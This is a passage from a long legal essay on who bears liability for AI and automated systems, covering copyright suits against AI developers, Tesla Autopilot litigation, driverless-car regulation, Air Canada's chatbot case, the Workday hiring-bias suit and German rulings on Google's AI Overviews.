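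Despite his comparison with a reader, Alsup held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. Facing possible liability of more than $1 trillion, Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025).

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said that it would be a different case if they had. Comparing a model to a human learner offers developers little protection when the model reproduces what it learned, because people who learn songs by heart still infringe if they publish them as their own. In 1976 an American court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" with "My Sweet Lord", although it accepted that he had copied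 the tune subconsciously.

### Who makes an infringing copy

When a model's output infringes copyright, a court has to decide which person or company is liable. Under American law, whoever makes the copy is a direct infringer, and is liable even without knowing that the copy infringes. A person or company can also be liable as a secondary infringer for someone else's copying, for example by encouraging it.

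Most American courts require volitional conduct for direct infringement. This means that the defendant's own act must have caused the copy, and it has little to do with whether the defendant wanted to infringe. The owner of a photocopier, for example, is not automatically liable for what customers copy on it. Courts developed the requirement in the 1990s for internet companies whose computers copied whatever users sent through them.

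The leading case on machines that obey customers is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2008. The cable company Cablevision let its customers record television programmes on machines on its own premises. The judges held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. They distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from giving a command to a system that "automatically obeys commands". An employee who is asked for a copy is the one who makes it, and the employer is usually responsible. A developer that relies on this case therefore needs the court to see its AI as the recording machine. If the court saw the AI as more like the employee, the developer would be in the position of a copy shop whose staff make pirated copies of books on request.

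In his 2014 dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished the owner of a photocopier, who supplies no books, from a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films its customers can order. The service may therefore be a direct infringer even though it responds automatically. An image generator falls between the two because it has no list of pictures to order from, but its developer chose the training material that allows it to draw a particular character.

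The comparison with video recorders comes from the law of secondary liability. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for what people taped with its Betamax recorder, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 the Court held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable because it had promoted its service as a way to copy films and music illegally.

In 2026 the Court narrowed secondary liability further in *Cox v. Sony Music*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers shared music. A company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the company actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

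#### OpenAI against the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. In its replies, OpenAI described its AI both as an agent and as a tool. In a public statement the following month, it compared training to the broad education people receive and called the word-for-word copying a rare bug. In court, it accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts, over tens of thousands of attempts. By this account, the newspaper was the user and had made the copies itself.

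OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT, like Sony's Betamax video recorder, has substantial lawful uses. Judge Sidney Stein did not dismiss the case on this ground. In April 2025 he found it plausible that ordinary users were also infringing, given the newspapers' many examples and widely publicised incidents, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports. He also pointed to OpenAI's continuing relationship with its users, according to Best of AI's *Judge calls out OpenAI’s “straw man” argument in New York Times copyright* (2025). Sony had no part in what owners taped after it sold them a recorder, but OpenAI's computers process every prompt.

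The *Cox* ruling made that decision outdated. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim that it had contributed to its users' infringement, arguing that the newspapers could not show the necessary intent. The Times then dropped the claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News replace it with a new theory against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

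OpenAI has therefore largely won the argument that it is not liable for its users' copying, but it still faces claims about its own. In a related suit by the publisher Ziff Davis, the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) lists copying for training and infringement through ChatGPT's outputs as separate direct claims, neither of which OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss. The more firmly the Supreme Court limits liability for other people's copying, the more it matters whether the developer or the user makes the output. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI in the Times case's dispute over training, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026).

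#### Midjourney against Disney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters from franchises such as Star Wars and Marvel. Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has joined the cases. Midjourney's reply in August 2025 described its system both as an agent and as a tool. It said the system uses patterns and techniques that it learned from training images, "like any artist", and does not repeat the images themselves. It also said the system responds to what users ask for, and that the company cannot police tens of millions of users, who include the studios themselves. The company relies on copyright owners to tell it about infringing images.

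These statements could all be true. They cause a problem for Midjourney only if it compares its system to an artist when the system produces pictures as well as when it learns. An artist who paints Darth Vader on commission has copied Darth Vader, no matter who suggested it. Midjourney therefore needs to liken the system to an artist during training but treat it as a machine when a user enters a prompt.

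The studios also describe Midjourney as a machine: in their complaint, Disney and Universal call it a "virtual vending machine". The company that runs a vending machine decides what it sells, whereas a video recorder's owner decides what to put in it. Both sides therefore treat the AI as a tool but disagree about who chose its contents. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, also places responsibility on Midjourney, but he describes it as an agent. He argues that Midjourney "created the work", unlike YouTube, which did not create the videos that people upload.

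How a company markets a generator may decide part of the dispute. MiniMax, a Chinese company that the studios have also sued, advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", which resembles Grokster's conduct more than Sony's. Midjourney argues that no evidence shows it displayed the studios' works or encouraged users to copy them, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). In July 2026 it asked the court to throw out the claim that it contributed to users' infringement. The studios answered in August that they had alleged plenty of evidence of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They added that the motion did not address their separate theory of vicarious liability, under which a company can be liable for infringement that it could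 have controlled and that it profits from.

The case has not reached trial. At the end of September 2026, the court approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos it had used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

Midjourney has also asked the court to make the studios disclose how they use AI, according to *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* (Moon, 2026). Film companies have an interest in describing AI as a tool. In 2023 their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, complained that the Copyright Office defined generative AI so broadly that the definition might cover technology its members use "to assist creators in making motion pictures". The studios can hold that view and still sue Midjourney, but they would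 contradict themselves if they used a similar generator in a similar way, claimed to have authored its images, and told the court that Midjourney's users have no control over theirs.

#### Rulings from Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts each held an AI developer responsible for what its model had produced, though on different legal grounds.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple requests that named the song. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts.

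The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, since such simple prompts could extract the words, and that the German exception for analysing text and data did not cover this copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the company had chosen the training data, built and trained the models and run the service. A user who asks for a song's lyrics has chosen the song, much as Cablevision's customers chose a programme, but the court did not think this made the user responsible instead. The ruling was open to appeal when issued.

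Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London over the use of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The High Court therefore never decided who makes an infringing copy when a user asks for one. On Getty's remaining copyright claim, the court held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an "infringing copy" because the model does not store the photographs. Getty later got permission to appeal that point.

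Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, and on that claim the court did have to decide who was responsible for the model's output. Early versions of the model had sometimes produced images with a distorted Getty or iStock watermark. Stability argued that users control what the model generates. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, reasoning that users had not asked for watermarks, and that Stability controlled the training images and could have removed the marked ones.

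### One short prompt

Suppose a user types "Spider-Man reading a newspaper on the subway" into an image generator and gets a picture that looks like a film still. That picture raises several of the disputes above.

The user is almost certainly not the picture's author in the United States. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, her seven words supplied an idea, and the system determined the pose, the lighting and the other passengers. The Beijing court might also reject her claim, because she made few of the choices that it credited to Li. Her use of the character could defeat her claim even if she had painted the picture by hand, because the Copyright Act does not protect any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material.

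She may still be an infringer. She asked for Spider-Man by name and gave the command that produced the picture, so under the reasoning of the Cablevision case the copy is hers. It would not matter that she meant no harm or knew nothing about copyright. Fair use could protect her, for instance if the picture was part of a parody. Randall McCarthy, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, adds that an output may be only a draft that the user will change before using it. If she has such a defence, she is neither the picture's author nor an infringer.

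The developer may be liable whether or not the user is, because two parties can cause the same copy. A court that followed the Munich reasoning would hold the developer responsible because it chose the training data and ran the service. An American court might reach the same result by treating the developer as a service that supplies the content, as Scalia suggested, or it might decide that the user alone made the copy. The Supreme Court's recent ruling in *Cox* does not settle this, because it concerns responsibility for other people's copying.

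Authorship and copying are different legal questions, because an author has to originate expression, while a copier only has to cause someone else's expression to appear again. Anyone who photocopies a comic book is responsible for copying every line in it but has authored none of them, and a fan who draws Spider-Man in a new scene may both create something and infringe. This distinction is the best reply to the apparent contradiction in telling a user that the machine did too much for her to be the author but that she did enough to be the copier. It also lets the developer say that its users cause the copies while denying that they are artists.

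The reply does not justify changing one's account of the facts. If the user tells the Copyright Office that she decided how the light fell and where the figure sat, and tells Disney that the machine decided both, one of those statements is false. Developers can likewise be contradicted by their own documentation. The Copyright Office relied on Midjourney's descriptions of its service when it found, in Allen's case, that the system does not treat prompts "as direct instructions". If Midjourney told a court that users dictate the details of each image, the studios could quote that finding and the documentation behind it. It would be safer for Midjourney to say only that users choose the subject.

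Even that narrower claim fails when the user did not choose the subject. If she had typed "a masked hero on the subway" and the picture had still shown Spider-Man, she would not have created the character or asked for it. A court could still find that she had made a copy, since direct infringement does not require knowledge. But the developer could not say that the copying was her idea, just as Stability could not say that its users had wanted the watermarks.

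## Cars sold as self-driving and defended as driver aids

How well a carmaker can defend itself by blaming the driver for a crash depends partly on what it told the driver about the car. Tesla has advertised self-driving since 2016, but it has also insisted, in manuals, in dashboard warnings and through its lawyers, that the driver must watch the road. Google, by contrast, asked the American government in 2015 to accept the software in its planned car as the driver.

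### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself in some conditions but may hand control back to the driver. A Level 4 car needs no human help within set limits, such as a particular city, and a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. Tesla's Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving it sells to car owners are both Level 2 systems. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car unit, runs Level 4 taxis.

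A Level 2 car may complete a journey without the driver touching anything. It is then fair to say the car drove itself, but the driver still had to watch for anything it might miss. Many of Tesla's disputed statements describe how much of the driving the car does without making clear who has to watch.

### What Tesla told buyers and drivers

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that every car leaving the factory had the hardware needed for "Level 5 Autonomy". Tesla's website promised full self-driving hardware "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The hardware claim stayed on the site's Autopilot page until August 2024 (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

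In 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving with Autopilot engaged and told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that "the car is driving itself". Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged. From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

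Tesla gave drivers of the 2019 Model S different instructions, which it listed in a motion filed after it lost a trial in August 2025 (Tesla, 2025). The manual told drivers to watch the road, keep control of the car and be ready to take over at any time, and said that the car would not stop for a stop sign by itself. Before first using Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, drivers had to accept its limits on the touchscreen, and a reminder appeared every time they used it afterward. Musk had also cautioned that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs.

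A car could have the hardware for full self-driving while its current software still needs supervision, so the hardware claim doesn't contradict the manual, although it may be false for other reasons. The video is harder to reconcile with Tesla's position in court. If the person in the seat is there only for legal reasons, the car doesn't need anyone to watch the road, but Tesla tells courts that it does. Tesla can reply that it was showing what its cars would do in future, but the car in the video was using Autopilot, a name customers already knew from their own cars.

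### The Benavides trial

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked off the road (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which prevented the car's cruise control from braking. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

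McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). The jury still had to decide whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

The plaintiffs' experts found three faults in the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although it could have blocked the system by location. The car checked that drivers were paying attention by sensing their hands on the wheel rather than watching them with a camera. Its automatic emergency braking responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane. All three criticisms hold even if the car is only a badly designed tool. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how much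 care people took in making it. A court following that approach would examine the same features.

Tesla's marketing was relevant at trial because Florida law can treat a product as defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising can affect what consumers expect. Bloom therefore let the jury hear what Musk had said about Autopilot in general. She excluded statements that were clearly about the future or applied only to fully self-driving cars, a limit that Tesla says the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly ignored. At the close of evidence, she also ruled that Musk's statements could not justify punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them.

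In Tesla's account of the testimony, McGee knew that he had to watch the road and that the car would not stop for a stop sign. This is good evidence that the advertising did not mislead him about either point. It is less useful against the claim of defective design, because that test depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, not on what McGee expected.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was a little under $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Electrek reports that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. Blaming the driver still saved Tesla roughly $86 million, the share of the compensation that the jury assigned to McGee.

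In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged that court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The same day, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in a brief that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and its lawyer pointed out that the jury had mainly blamed the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The Florida attorney general's office has also supported Tesla. Electrek reported that a bill in the state legislature to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March. The appeal was still pending after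 the July briefs.

### Tesla's case against the driver

Tesla has a serious argument that McGee alone caused the crash. In the 75 seconds before the impact, the car sounded an alert to put his hands on the wheel and showed four visual warnings, including one that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. He had never read the manual, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla's tests of the top-rated cars of 2019 found none that could have avoided the collision, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that no Level 2 car of that year could have stopped at the sign by itself. Tesla also argues that carmakers will drop safety features if juries punish them whenever a reckless driver overrides one.

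The warnings matter less if the maker knows that drivers ignore them. Tesla admitted that it knew of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had been using Autosteer. Bloom told the jurors to consider only whether Tesla knew about those crashes, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. A company with that knowledge has reason to restrict where the system works or monitor drivers more closely, in addition to telling them to pay attention. But the plaintiffs also had to show that such changes would have prevented this crash. Tesla says their experts only speculated about that, and it is hard to know how a driver who was ignoring one set of alerts would have responded to another.

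The argument from warnings succeeded in another case, *Tesla v. Banner*. In 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that the estate of a man who died in a 2018 Model 3 could not seek punitive damages. It held that the Autopilot features were "state-of-the-art" and that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse". Bloom distinguished that case because the *Banner* record did not seem to include evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla says the two records are essentially the same, so the Eleventh Circuit may have to compare them.

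Tesla also won an earlier jury trial over a fatal crash, in California in 2023. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a suit by investors who said Musk had exaggerated the safety of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges relied on Tesla's statements that the system needed a "fully attentive driver". They understood Musk to mean that drivers were safer with the technology than without it. The caveat about an attentive driver, which makes Autopilot a tool, therefore protected Tesla's statements to investors as well as to drivers.

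Federal accident investigators have supported Tesla's account of at least one crash, in which a Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Many other claims end without a ruling. Tesla settled another death suit in September 2026, as Carscoops reported in *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), and a settlement does not establish whether the driver or the design was at fault.

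### California's advertising case

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers through the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the website's promise of trips with "no action required". The DMV did not have to decide who had caused a crash to bring this case. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not.

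Tesla argued that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, but an administrative law judge sided with the department after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). On this view, an advertisement can be unlawful even if one reading of it is true, which makes misleading ambiguity easier to prove than a contradiction.

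The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped the Autopilot name and discontinued the feature in the United States and Canada. On 17 February 2026 the DMV ruled that Tesla could keep selling cars.

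Four days earlier, though, Tesla had sued to overturn the original finding (Carscoops, 2026). Tesla claims in the suit that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026). Tesla can consistently change the names and deny that they were ever misleading, and it has a practical reason to contest the finding, since people suing over crashes or purchases would like to cite it. By October 2026 Tesla had also dropped the "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

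Buyers have had more trouble challenging Tesla's claims than the DMV has. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let thousands of buyers sue together over the claim that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. It is harder for buyers to sue as a group when a company spreads its claims over web pages, press conferences and newsletters than when it prints them on a label, even if more people hear them.

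An individual who relied on a particular claim avoids that problem. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let misrepresentation claims proceed, finding it plausible that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading. He dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed information.

### Google's request to call the software a driver

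Google planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals because it feared passengers might make the car less safe by interfering with the software. Federal safety standards were written for cars with a human driver, defined as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, how to certify a car without such a driver.

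Google wanted "driver" to mean the self-driving system in one list of rules and whoever sat in the left front seat in another, even though that person could not drive. Under the second reading, for example, Google could put warning lights where that passenger would see them. Google was open about asking for both readings, but in each case it chose the one that suited its design.

In *Interpretation ID*, a letter of 4 February 2016, NHTSA reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also called the self-driving system "an item of motor vehicle equipment". The two descriptions were compatible because the system did the driving, while Google, as the manufacturer, still had to certify that the car met safety standards.

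A Fortune report (2016) called the decision a major step toward approval for autonomous vehicles. Google's gain was useful but limited. Where a rule said the driver must be able to operate a control, it was enough for the software to operate it. The view behind the car could go to the software's sensors instead of a person's eyes. But NHTSA had no tests for whether the sensors detected enough, so it would not yet accept that the car complied.

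The agency could not reinterpret other rules. The brake standard required a foot control, and the agency observed that the system had "neither feet nor hands". For these rules, Google would have to ask for exemptions or wait for new ones. In the letter, the agency interpreted equipment standards and did not make the software liable for crashes or traffic offences.

### Traffic tickets without a driver

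State law covers traffic offences, and in California police ordinarily ticket the human driver for a moving violation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. There was nobody in the driver's seat to ticket, so they reported the error to the company. Driverless cars could still get parking tickets, because a car's owner is responsible for those whether or not anybody was driving.

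California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to fix this, and the law took effect in July 2026. If a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. Because the law specifies that the manufacturer receives the notice, nobody has to decide whether the software is a driver.

A person who runs a red light pays a fine and gets points on their licence, but the law sets no fine for a company that receives a notice. The notice mainly gives the DMV a record to use when deciding whether to investigate the company or restrict its permit. This may be more effective than small fines, since a repeated error can affect a whole fleet, but only if the DMV acts on the notices.

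### Tesla with no one at the wheel

Tesla began running its own taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it started offering some rides without one. Texas traffic law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator. Claims Journal reports that in October 2026 Tesla faced an investigation into a claim that its robotaxis had been speeding in school zones. If the claim is true, Tesla cannot blame a customer for failing to slow down.

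Nearly all of Tesla's defence in the Benavides case assumed a driver like McGee. Its motion argued that safety features may embolden a few reckless people "for as long as drivers remain at the wheel". A driverless taxi, like those Waymo already runs, has no driver to bear two-thirds of the fault. Its passengers have no duty to watch the road, so warnings about paying attention would be pointless. If its own driverless taxi crashed, Tesla could still argue that the design was reasonable, that another road user caused the crash, or that no system could have avoided it.

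Tesla can consistently call its taxis autonomous and the cars it sells supervised, but the way it runs the taxis will be evidence about the cars it sells. Tesla allows the taxis to operate only within an area it has chosen, and the plaintiffs' experts said McGee's car should have had that kind of limit. After a crash in a recent car, a plaintiff could ask why Tesla restricts where its own cars drive themselves but not where its customers use a similar system.

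## Who answers for a chatbot's words or a hiring score

When a chatbot has misled a customer or software has rejected a job applicant, companies have blamed the chatbot itself, the businesses that bought the software, the websites the AI summarised, or the user's breach of the terms of use.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot said that Moffatt could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even after travelling. In fact, the airline did not accept applications after the trip, and the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee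 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

Air Canada tried to avoid paying back less than C$900 by arguing that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The airline did not explain why, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

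Those words are often attributed to the airline, including by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI and Liability* (2026), but they are Rivers's paraphrase. The argument he recorded was broader, because it would also have freed Air Canada from responsibility for what its telephone staff told customers. The agent description also supported the argument poorly, since a company is generally responsible for what its representatives say in the course of their work.

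Rivers called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. He awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the fares, with the rest for interest and tribunal fees.

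The decision leaves companies some possible defences. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a statement to be careless as well as false. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care and that the wrong answer was a rare failure. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could have protected it.

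The airline also did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may only have returned prepared answers. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a system with much more technical autonomy.

Companies that sell AI to lenders have drawn lessons from the case. In Global Finance's *AI and Lenders*, Naeem Siddiqi, an adviser at the software company SAS, calls AI just a tool and concludes that the lender is liable if the AI miscalculates a figure or takes a borrower's race into account. David Yahalomi, a founder of a loan-management software company, suggests treating AI like an employee whose work needs checking. An employer answers for its employees as well as its tools, so the lender would probably be liable under either description, and neither puts any liability on the company that sold the software.

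### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says that since 2017 he has applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there.

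In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case. It argued that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws against discrimination by employers did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue.

#### Why the vendor could be an agent

Lin began with the laws' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. She held that another company can be liable in its own right if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than just applying each employer's criteria mechanically.

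Lin did not think it mattered that software did this work. Earlier courts had asked which function the employer handed over, not how the other company performed it. In one case, a benefits administrator was liable for using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher retirement payments than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

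At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical program that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, with the vendor's knowledge but not the employers'. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the filter. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for discrimination that the vendor had planned.

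Lin's reasoning does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. The technical autonomy of Workday's software matters because it is evidence of how much of the hiring work the employers had handed over.

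The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had argued for a similar rule. *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers* reports that the agency considered a vendor to be an employer's agent if the vendor had significant authority to act for the employer. The agency said this may be the case when the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure that the vendor runs.

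Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the purpose of the practice. Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that the software had discriminated against anyone.

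#### What Workday told customers and the court

Workday's website helped Mobley's case. Lin quoted its promise to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning a candidate means deciding the outcome of their application, which can mean rejecting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the same court in November 2026 that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

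Both statements could be true. If a hospital sets the software to reject applicants without a nursing licence, the rejection is automatic but the hospital has made the decision. The statements would conflict if the software ranked applicants by patterns that Workday had trained it to find, and the hospital never looked at the lowest-ranked ones. Mobley's lawyers therefore need evidence of both how the software produced the rankings and how employers used them.

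#### The dispute over group claims

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In 2026 she refused another request to dismiss claims, as Sellers reported that June in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group pursuing the age claim and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

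Workday now uses the tool description to argue that the applicants have too little in common to sue together. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's account of the three features at issue, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

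Lin rejected a similar argument in 2024, when she found it plausible that a component common to all the employers' versions was discriminating. The applicants now have to support that allegation with evidence. If Workday succeeds, the applicants would have to sue one by one, which few people can afford to do over a single rejected application. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027 and that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

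### Google's search summaries

Google both develops its AI search summaries, called AI Overviews, and shows them to the public, so it has no business customer to blame. It says instead that the summaries "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Two German courts assessed that description within a week and reached different results.

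#### The publisher in Munich

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. That search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also described how the supposed scam worked and gave readers advice on what to do. The summary had linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and one of its sources was a law firm's warning that had nothing to do with the publisher.

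The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email and through its online form, then went to court. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction against most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The same court had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics six months earlier.

Google argued that it only ran a search engine that displayed other people's information. In Germany, a search engine usually has to act on a page it lists only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The judges held that this rule did not apply because the summary was Google's own statement. The AI had evaluated the search results, presented them in its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

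Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could discover the truth by looking further. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

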